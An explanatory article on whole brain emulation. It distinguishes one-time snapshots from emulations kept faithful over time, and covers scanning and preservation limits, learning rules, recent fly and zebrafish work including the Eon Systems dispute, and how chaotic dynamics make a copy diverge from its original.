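# Whole-person emulation: one-time copies and emulations kept faithful over time

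## The difference between a copy of a person and an emulation kept faithful over time

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning the brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as roundworms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Descriptions of the idea often stop when the model starts running. But the person and a working model of her both keep changing after that, so it becomes unclear which version of her the model should be faithful to.

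Suppose a clinic scans a woman without harming her and starts a copy of her on a computer the same day. Ten years later, her brother asks the copy for her opinion on whether the family should sell the house they grew up in. On the day of the scan, she would have said no. The woman has since paid for two new roofs and nursed their father there, and she would now say yes. The copy has spent the ten years working in a virtual office, rarely thinks about the house, and would leave the decision to the brother. "Her opinion" could mean the opinion of the woman on the day of the scan, of the woman now alive, or of the woman the copy has become, and a more accurate scan would not settle which one the brother wants.

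Assuming that the scan is harmless is optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom centred their roadmap on slicing and imaging preserved tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe mapping synapses (the connections between neurons) as a process that destroys the brain and is done after death. After such a scan, the woman would not be alive to consult ten years later, and the brother could choose only between the other two.

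The difference matters for the long-term future. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies of people among the uses of emulation, and Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, expects simulated people to become most of the population, so whole societies could descend from scans of people long dead. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky also describes virtual states that block any change in who holds power. If copied minds ran such states for centuries, much would depend on whether they still judged as their originals would have.

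### What makes a model an emulation

Many people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them in a footnote, with a small piece of mathematics. They describe a system by two equations:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The state, x(t), is everything about the system at time t that affects what it does next. For the woman, it includes the wiring of her brain, the strength of each connection, and the electrical and chemical activity at that instant. I stands for the inputs, such as the light reaching her eyes. The update rule, f, takes the present state and the inputs and gives the state one time step later. O(t) is the output, what she says and does, and g is the rule that determines the output from the state. Her opinion about the house can be part of x(t) for years and appear in O(t) only when somebody asks.

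A model of her has the same two equations, written in capitals: X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)) and O(t) = G(X(t)). It is a simulation if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. Its starting state is X(0) = x(0) + ε2, where ε2 is the small error in the scan. After that, the gap between the two states, |x(t) − X(t)|, must stay below a small limit, ε1.

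An emulation must also satisfy F = f, which means that the model changes from moment to moment by the same law as the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the equality need hold only "up to a bijective transformation". A brain holds ions and proteins where a computer holds numbers, so their states cannot literally be equal and must instead be matched by a one-to-one mapping, h. The condition then becomes h(f(I, x)) = F(I, h(x)), which means that letting the brain take a step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating its state first and then letting the computer take the step.

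The condition is meant to exclude models that reach the right outputs by another route, through a cleverly built G. Zanichelli and colleagues, who keep the 2008 distinction, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and stated views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

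F = f constrains how the model's state changes, but it doesn't specify what state the model ends up in. Most of what distinguishes the woman from her brother (memories, habits, opinions) is part of the state. The update rule is how neurons and synapses work, which is largely the same in both of them, so a model started from the brother's scan could satisfy F = f just as well. And because the state keeps changing, a model can satisfy F = f for ten years and end up with few of its original opinions, as people do.

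The definition also compares the two systems under identical inputs, but from Monday evening the woman's inputs, such as the leaking roof, differ from the copy's, such as the virtual office. Even with a flawless scan (ε2 = 0) and a perfect update rule, the copy's state after ten years, X(T), will differ from hers, x(T), without the emulation having failed. The brother's three possible answers come from the three states x(0), x(T) and X(T).

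An emulation of a brain probably can't meet the strict version of the definition, because chaotic dynamics would make the two states diverge even under the same inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow an emulation to depart from its original, as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. So "faithful" can mean two things. An emulation has trajectory fidelity if it does what the original actually does, moment by moment. It has distributional fidelity if it responds to each situation with the same range and frequency of responses as the original would. Suppose the woman, asked about the house on a hundred comparable mornings, would refuse to sell on ninety and waver on ten. A copy with distributional fidelity would also refuse on ninety and waver on ten, though perhaps not on the same mornings.

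By the softer standard, a change of mind is not a fault in itself. "Drift" is best reserved for gradual change that takes a running emulation outside the range of ways the original could have developed. The copy might lose interest in the house because it has made a life elsewhere, which is ordinary development. But it has drifted if it loses interest in everything because the software weakens old connections slightly faster than her brain would have. The brother might not be able to tell which had happened if all he could see was that the copy no longer cared about the house.

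### Four things the word "copy" can cover

With the definition in hand, it is possible to separate four things that all pass for a copy of the woman.

| | What it stores | What runs | Where the inputs come from | What it should match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One measured state, x(0) | Nothing, until someone starts it | Nowhere | The woman on the Monday |
| Free-running emulation | Its own latest state, X(t) | A model of her brain with F = f | Its own surroundings, virtual or physical | Some way in which Monday's woman could have developed under those inputs |
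| Tracked emulation | Its latest state and the measurements of her so far | The same model, with a step that corrects it | Her surroundings, as far as sensors capture them; the corrections come from measurements of her | The woman now alive |
| Whole-person emulation | The states of her brain, body and surroundings | Linked models of all three | Mostly the emulated body and surroundings, with corrections from her while she lives | The woman as she changes, and after her death the ways she could have gone on |

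A snapshot is a stored record and does nothing by itself, but it is the only one of the four that keeps Monday's opinion. To get that opinion, the brother would have to start a new run from the file and ask the question immediately. But he would presumably want to mention the roofs and their father's illness, and each thing he explains moves the new copy a little further from its Monday state. He can always discard the run and start again from the file.

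A free-running emulation starts from a snapshot, then runs on its own inputs with no further correction from the original. Writers on uploading (the informal name for whole brain emulation) tend to have this in mind. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain, and also that it will carry on separately and be shaped by its own experiences. The two assumptions are consistent only if the first describes the start of the run and the second everything after it. Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes follows this order. Each digital person at first thinks just like the person it came from, and their experiences and ways of thinking diverge over time.

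A tracked emulation is repeatedly corrected using new measurements of the living woman. The nearest thing in current engineering is the digital twin, which the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines as a virtual counterpart of a real system that, among other things, takes in new data from that system as it runs. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (Muzy, 2026) sorts brain models into four levels by how closely they are linked to the brain. At the two lower levels, measurements only help to set the model up, and each run starts afresh. At the third, the model keeps one continuous state that live measurements update, but it does not act on the brain. At the fourth, the model also acts on the brain, for instance by electrical stimulation. A tracked emulation needs the third level. A free-running emulation fits the scheme awkwardly because it resembles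 a lower-level model whose single run never ends, so it has a continuous state but measurements never update it.

An input, such as news of a leaking roof, passes through the update rule and becomes part of the emulation's experience, whereas a correction changes X(t) directly to match what the measurements imply about the woman's state. A model with a poor update rule can therefore track her closely for years without emulating her, if the corrections come often enough. The National Academies' definition of a twin does not require F = f. The poor rule would become apparent once the corrections stopped, as they must when she dies.

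No emulation of a whole human brain has been kept faithful over time. In a 2026 review summarised in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that a twin of someone's brain must keep up with learning, ageing and illness. They describe today's models as largely static. In their view, how faithful a twin can be depends less on the number of neurons in the model than on how finely and completely scientists can measure the living brain, and whether they can keep renewing those measurements.

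Here "whole-person emulation" means an emulation of a person together with their body and surroundings, kept faithful over time. The term is not established, though Sandberg and Bostrom use "person emulation" to mean either an emulation of a particular mind or an emulation that can fill a social role.

The wider scope follows a design that Sandberg and Bostrom sketch for any working emulation. A brain emulator sends motor signals to a body simulator, which turns them into movement. An environment simulator calculates how the surroundings respond, and the result returns through the simulated body as sensation. In the notation above, much of I, which used to arrive from outside, becomes part of a larger x(t) that the computer has to calculate. How good the simulated body and surroundings need to be is a hard question, but a brain model with neither would soon be inadequate. Sandberg and Bostrom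 cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

### Levels of success, and how a copy can lose them

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what an emulation project might achieve. The lowest rungs are a parts list of the brain, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two. They do not count these as emulation, and in the terms used above they are the makings of a snapshot. At level 3 the model shows basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or a waking state. At level 4 it has the full range of human behaviour and learning, without being anyone in particular. A particular person enters with the levels above that:

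- Level 5, individual brain emulation. The model's activity is characteristic of one brain and resembles that brain more than any other. It keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.
- Level 6a, social role-fit emulation. The model can fill a social role, such as a job, and other people accept it there. In the limiting case it passes a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whose answers they are getting.
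- Level 6b, mind emulation. The model has conscious experience of the same kind that the original brain would have produced.
- Level 6c, personal identity emulation. It is correct to call the model a continuation of the original mind, so that the person about to undergo the scan has reason to care about its future as her own.

They do not examine the three parts of level 6 further because they consider these poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They also leave open whether a model that reaches level 5 would achieve any part of level 6.

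The levels don't specify when an emulation must meet them, and a copy can meet one on its first evening but no longer meet it years later. On the Monday evening, the copy remembers everything the woman remembers, and it might well pass a personalised Turing test in which her brother types questions from another room. Ten years later, he could ask who sat next to him at their father's funeral, which took place after the copy was made. A free-running copy wouldn't know unless somebody had told it, while a tracked one might pass. The other half of level 6a could favour the free-running copy, because it has had ten years of practice at its job in the virtual office and may be better at it than she ever was.

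A copy can stop meeting level 5 without anything going wrong. Level 5 requires most of the memories of the scanned brain. People forget, so a copy that forgets at the human rate will eventually lose a good part of what it knew on the Monday, and so will the woman herself. A copy that forgot nothing would meet that part of level 5 for longer, but it would be a worse emulation. Level 4 also implies change, since its description includes long-term dynamics and a full capacity for learning. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise require even a minimal brain emulation to grow and prune connections, and they rate models by the timescales over which they learn, from seconds through days to years. They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which measures how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. For a copy in its tenth year, somebody still has to decide whether that reference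 is the woman as she was on the Monday or as she is today.

The conscious experience in level 6b would depend on what the computer is doing at the time, so new measurements of the woman would seem to make little difference to it. The experience could perhaps continue even if the emulation diverged greatly from her. For level 6c, the answer depends on disputed theories of personal identity. The roadmap describes that level from the viewpoint of the woman looking ahead before the scan, and does not settle whether her reason to care about the copy should weaken as the copy changes.

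The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines a whole brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales, and it lets the emulation modify itself. This is a demanding test of whether the program is still human, but it doesn't test which human it is. A copy that had deleted its memories of the house, the brother and the Monday could still pass.

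## What a one-time copy has to capture

A snapshot of the woman has to record her state on the Monday, x(0), in enough detail for a computer to calculate her later states from it. The usual plan has five steps. After her death, technicians preserve her brain, image it, trace its neurons and synapses through the images, assign parameters such as the strength of each synapse, and add update rules so that the model can run. Each step can lose information in a different way.

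### Preserving the brain

Brain cells begin to break down once blood stops flowing, and no microscope can recover a connection that has dissolved, so technicians try to preserve the tissue with chemicals as soon as they can. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work in biostasis (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later) when even future technology could no longer trace 95% of synapses to their cells, assuming that cooling began within minutes of cardiac arrest. Most respondents thought the chance of tracing them would fall to 50% somewhere between three hours and five days. People in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists, as McKenzie and colleagues admit. If someone died alone and wasn't found for a week, too little would probably be left to scan.

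Fixation also stops the brain's activity. It preserves much of the slow part of x(0) but loses most of the fast part. The slow part is the wiring and synapse strengths, which can last for years. The fast part is the voltages, firing and chemical concentrations, many of which change within milliseconds. If long-term memories depended on unbroken electrical activity, no fixed brain could contain them.

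The best human evidence that long-term memory and personality don't depend on continuous electrical activity comes from surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, which some operations on the aorta require, the surgical team cools the patient and stops the circulation. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest arrest that surgeons consider safe for the nervous system. According to *Structural brain preservation*, the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time without major impact on long-term memory or personality. Avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold provide similar evidence. Short-term memory probably depends more on ongoing electrical activity. After such an interruption, a woman who didn't want to sell her house would still know that, but she might not know what her brother had said to her just before it.

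The brain's electrical silence during circulatory arrest isn't always complete. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* monitored 36 patients but obtained usable brain-wave recordings from only nine, three of whom showed slow delta waves during the arrest. In mice, *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge* found that synaptic structures stayed in place while cooling to about 22°C reversibly weakened electrical activity. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes roundworms that kept a learned behaviour after freezing and revival, although nobody has independently replicated that experiment and a roundworm has only about 300 neurons.

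All this supports the claim that long-term memory can survive a pause in electrical activity, but it doesn't show that a scan can read the memory. A cooled patient keeps her proteins, receptors and ion channels, and when the surgeons warm her, her cells resume working without anyone having to specify how. A static scan records only some of those molecules, and the computer has to supply the rest. Among the biostasis workers, 17 of 21 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, but four respondents said that no indirect measurement could convince them that a preserved brain still held a person's memories.

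### From images to a wiring diagram

Next, technicians cut the fixed brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. The experts who met in Oxford in 2007 to prepare Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) can be 50 nanometres across or less. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres in each direction would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

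Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons well but give little information about their chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it, or which ion channels a neuron has. Mistaking an inhibitory synapse for an excitatory one would make the emulation stimulate a neuron it should suppress. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and they think an emulation probably needs to include all of their interactions because neuromodulation affects mood, learning, perception and consciousness. A copy without them might remember an event perfectly well and feel nothing about it. Expansion microscopy could help capture some of this chemistry, because it preserves labels on chosen proteins while swelling the tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can resolve the synapses.

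A scan of the brain alone would lose some of the woman's control over her body, because the spinal cord also learns. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a generic cord might adapt to her brain, but that her simulated body might be essentially paralysed for months of subjective time first. The cord has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so scanning it too would add little work.

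Software then follows each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct the mistakes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that proofreading a fly larva's brain map suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. They warn that missed synapses in a person's brain map could erase or distort memories, which would look like retrograde amnesia. The woman might wake up with no memory of her childhood summers in the house, or remember the wrong people being there.

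No one knows how many missed synapses would do this. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still preferred lines at much the same angles as before. But a preference for an angle is much simpler than a memory of a summer. The pattern of errors should matter too. A brain might tolerate a million omissions scattered at random better than a smaller number that all fell on the thinnest axons, because surviving synapses of one type can't easily replace lost synapses of another.

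According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of tracing has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval zebrafish.

### Parameters and learning rules

A wiring diagram still doesn't run. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a table whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. The table doesn't contain the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Most models of this kind fill the gaps with a simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. In simplified form:

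τ dv_i/dt = −(v_i − v_rest) + c Σ_j A_ij s_j(t)

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, which leaks back towards its resting value, v_rest, at a speed set by τ; s_j(t) represents recent spikes from neuron j, and c converts synapse counts into strengths. When v_i reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole adult fly brain this way in 2024. They gave every neuron the same τ and threshold, and found a single value of c for the entire brain by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to produce a feeding response. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

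This shortcut may not work for people. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives their function, whereas function in the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A single value of c gives equal strength to any two groups with the same number of synapses, however experience has changed them. In the woman's brain, differences in strength between such groups might hold much of what she has learned. Diaries and recordings might fill some gaps, but a modeller who filled the rest with human averages would risk producing a plausible human being who wasn't her. That would be level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, and emulating the woman requires level 5.

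The largest brain simulation so far had as many neurons as a person, but almost none of the actual connections in the brain it was modeled on. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, simulating about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of real speed. According to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and used only 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

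The equation above has another gap, because A_ij never changes. Voltages rise and fall as the model runs, but nothing that happens leaves a lasting mark on the synapses. A copy of the woman built this way could discuss the house with her brother on Monday evening and would have no memory of it on Tuesday. To form new long-term memories, she would need a second rule that changes the synapses in response to activity:

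dA_ij/dt = L(activity of i, activity of j, local chemistry)

L is the learning rule, and A must now represent strengths as well as counts. Even a perfect scan can't supply L, just as a photograph of a chessboard doesn't show how the pieces move. A perfect scan combined with the wrong learning rule would produce a woman who was herself on the first evening but couldn't develop properly afterwards. If L strengthened synapses too readily, each new impression might overwrite older ones. If L ignored the chemical signals that accompany reward, she might no longer learn from success. These faults could be hard to notice in an hour's conversation, but they would accumulate over decades.

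Researchers have to work out the learning rule from living tissue observed over time. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined the wiring of part of the fish's hindbrain with other data to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The model covers one circuit that predicts sensory signals, which is far less than would be needed to model a person changing her mind about a house.

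Much of L is the same in everyone, but some of its parameters vary from person to person. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Common variants of it affect working memory, and hundreds of other places in the genome each have a tiny association with scores on intelligence tests. The clinic could read the woman's variants from her DNA, but it would still need to know what each one does to her synapses.

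### How much detail is enough

No snapshot can include everything, so the plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This means that below some level of detail, a model can replace the small-scale workings with a summary of their effects without changing what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old games console can work with bits and ignore the electric currents that carried them. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep affecting large ones, and a model that omits the small eddies becomes inaccurate.

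It isn't obvious which of these a brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decision. They accept that if the brain has no suitable cut-off at any level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. To compare the possible cut-offs, they use a list of eleven levels of detail, which is separate from their levels of success:

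| Level of detail | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, with the wiring typical of the species |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within cells |
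| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins join together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

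Participants in an informal poll at the 2007 workshop tended to favour levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9. John Fiala, who introduced the list, argued that capturing a specific individual requires at least level 4, and that level 6 or finer is probably necessary to capture everything ion channels and proteins contribute to computation.

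A poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence, and nobody has since settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues still call this a central, unresolved problem. The answer would greatly change what the scan has to record. A wiring diagram from an electron microscope provides much of what level 4 requires, but it mostly doesn't show the ion channels and chemical concentrations needed for levels 5 and 6.

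Distributional fidelity may allow a weaker assumption. Suppose a random event in one synapse sometimes decides whether the woman refuses to sell or wavers. A model without that synapse's molecules could still match how often she refuses, say on ninety mornings out of a hundred, by adding the right amount of random noise. It would fail only if the small events followed no discoverable probabilities.

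### Whether physics allows a harmless copy

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, takes up that possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He asks whether a machine could copy all the information in someone's brain that affects her behaviour, without harming her, and then predict what she would do given whatever she later saw and heard. The predictions need only be probabilities. A physicist can't tell when a radioactive atom will decay but can give accurate odds, and Aaronson asks whether people are at least that predictable.

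One possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem, which shows that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copies the state |0⟩ onto a blank to give |0⟩|0⟩, and turns |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the device receives the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must produce (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. But two independent copies of the superposition would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2, which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the device has failed to copy it. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement reveals only part of it and disturbs the rest.

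The same device can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩, which is why the theorem doesn't stop anyone copying a book. The theorem would be a problem for the woman's snapshot only if her behaviour depended on unknown quantum states. The standard reply is that it doesn't, because in a warm, wet brain, contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions very quickly, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in neurons would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. On this view, everything the brain uses to store memories and make decisions can be copied, like the letters in a book.

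Aaronson's worry requires only that microscopic events, such as the opening of an ion channel, sometimes grow through chaotic dynamics into different decisions, and that some of these events trace back to quantum states that nobody could have measured without disturbing them. It doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, so the strong argument from decoherence against that idea doesn't remove the worry. If the events follow known probabilities, a copy can use a random number generator and keep its distributional fidelity. Aaronson speculates that some of them may have no correct probabilities, because they depend on quantum states left undetermined since the beginning of the universe, which he calls "freebits". He treats whether such states exist in the brain as an open empirical question.

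Destroying the brain wouldn't avoid the theorem's limit, since no ordinary record can hold an unknown quantum state. Quantum teleportation can move such a state to new hardware, but it leaves no copy behind. Still, this is unlikely to matter for models at levels 4 to 6. There is no good evidence that behaviour depends on freebits, but plenty that it depends on receptors and neuromodulators, which today's scans miss.

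### Flies, fish and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a lower bar, the "minimal brain emulation", which is the least a model must have to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. They rate models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the detail within each neuron, plasticity, neuromodulation and the size of the time steps. They found no existing model that scored highly on all of these.

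The maps have improved faster than the models. The 2024 map of a female fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

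Larval zebrafish datasets come closest to what a snapshot needs. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) covers the brain and upper spinal cord of a seven-day-old fish, with more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. It also includes molecular labels for over 40,000 neurons, which supply some of the chemistry that electron microscopy doesn't show. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, researchers recorded neural activity in a six-day-old fish while it behaved, then sliced the same brain and mapped about 140,000 neurons. This gives both wiring and activity from one individual, although proofreading will take about 35 person-years and isn't finished. The activity was also recorded before the wiring was fixed, so the dataset lacks the fast state at the moment of fixation.

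In mammals, the maps cover only fragments of the brain. The best-known mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with more than 500 million synapses. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* counts around 82,000 neurons in it, while Zanichelli and colleagues give about 120,000. Researchers have identified some 16,000 neurons in a similar piece of human cortex, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of them.

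In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) described future human uploads that "should feel like you".

The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", using mappings the team set by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

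Critics objected that the controllers produced most of the visible behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports a related experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The team attached a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make it walk. If a worm's brain can drive a fly's legs, walking is poor evidence that a model has captured the fly, even though it is unclear how closely the experiment matches Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training, but Eon's own account describes imitation and hand-set mappings.

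Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees, but several people sympathetic to uploading also objected. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had advised Eon privately. In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he wrote that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" fits better, since no living fly sends it new data.

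The dispute was mostly about whether the model behaves like a fly. Nobody tested whether it behaves like the particular fly whose brain supplied the wiring, which is the kind of match the woman's brother would care about. The model also couldn't develop as that fly would have. Eon Systems lists learning, plasticity, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing, so the virtual fly would respond to its thousandth piece of banana much as it did to its first.

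## How quickly a copy and its original come apart

The parts of a person's state, x(t), change at very different speeds, so how long a copy takes to diverge depends on which part someone compares and how large a difference they will accept. The woman's copy would probably stop matching her spike for spike within seconds of starting to run, but it might share her opinion of the house for years.

### Three causes of divergence

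The first cause is that the woman and her copy receive different inputs from Monday evening on, when she drives home in the rain and the copy explores its virtual office.

Random noise would make a copy and its original diverge even in identical surroundings. In *ZAPBench*, a test of how well models can forecast brain activity, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) point out that synapses release their transmitters unpredictably and that the transmitter molecules bind to receptors at random. A random number generator could give the copy the same kind of noise, but the individual events would still differ from those in the original's brain.

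The third cause is sensitivity to small errors in the starting state. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical states grows roughly exponentially:

e(t) = e(0)·exp(λt)

Here e(0) is the error at the start, such as a small scanning mistake, and e(t) is the error after time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. The error multiplies by about 2.7 every 1/λ seconds if λ is positive and shrinks toward zero if λ is negative. The formula works only while the error is small. Growth levels off once the two states differ about as much as the same brain's states at two randomly chosen moments in its life.

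Setting e(t) equal to the largest acceptable error and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ)·ln(tolerance/e(0))

In a toy example with invented numbers, λ is 1 per second, the initial error is one millionth and the tolerance is one tenth. T is then ln(100,000), or about 11.5 seconds. A scan a thousand times more accurate would add only ln(1,000), or about 7 seconds. For T to reach a minute, the initial error would have to be about 10⁻²⁷.

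Sensitivity also amplifies the differences created by the other two causes. Even if the snapshot were perfect, with e(0) = 0, the first random event or drop of rain would create a small difference between the two states, which would then grow. Keeping the copy on the woman's path would require repeatedly correcting it with new measurements of her.

### Milliseconds to seconds

Nobody has measured λ for a human brain, because that would require running the same brain twice from almost the same state. Experimenters can get some idea of it by adding a spike to an animal's brain and watching what follows. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons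 it connects to.

From this amplification, they calculated that a neuron's voltage must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the rat feels. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which neurons carry information by how often they fire rather than exactly when. If so, a copy could lose the woman's exact spike times and still process information much as she does.

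The disturbance spreads in awake animals too. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of resting mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. A computer could identify which neuron the light had hit from the neighbours' activity, with about 60% accuracy among up to ten candidates, but this information faded soon after the stimulation ended.

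The fading shows only that the extra spikes no longer had a consistent effect across trials. In any single trial, the network might still have been on a different path from the one it would otherwise have taken, but the experiment could not test this.

In a computer model, researchers can run the same network with and without a disturbance. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated up to 100,000 simple neurons that inhibited one another, and deleted a single spike. One extra spike elsewhere made up for it almost at once, so the overall firing rate barely changed. But the detailed states of the two runs separated exponentially within milliseconds. The growth rate was about 0.9Kν, where K is the number of inputs to each neuron and ν is the average firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes per second, the growth rate is 9,000 per second. At this rate, making the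 initial error a thousand times smaller would delay the divergence by less than a millisecond, provided the error was still large enough to grow.

That proviso matters because very small errors in this network died out. Each path lay inside a narrow tube of stability, and only a disturbance large enough to knock the network out of its tube kept growing. A sufficiently accurate scan would therefore start the copy inside the right tube, but the tubes narrow as the network grows, in proportion to 1/√N for N neurons. If that scaling held from 100,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain, the tubes would be about 900 times narrower.

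The result also depends on how the model represents a spike. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) used neurons in which a spike builds up from an unstable voltage, as it does in real cells. Even the smallest errors grew in these networks. The networks lost about one bit of information about their earlier state per spike per neuron, roughly as much as a spike in sensory cortex carries about a stimulus.

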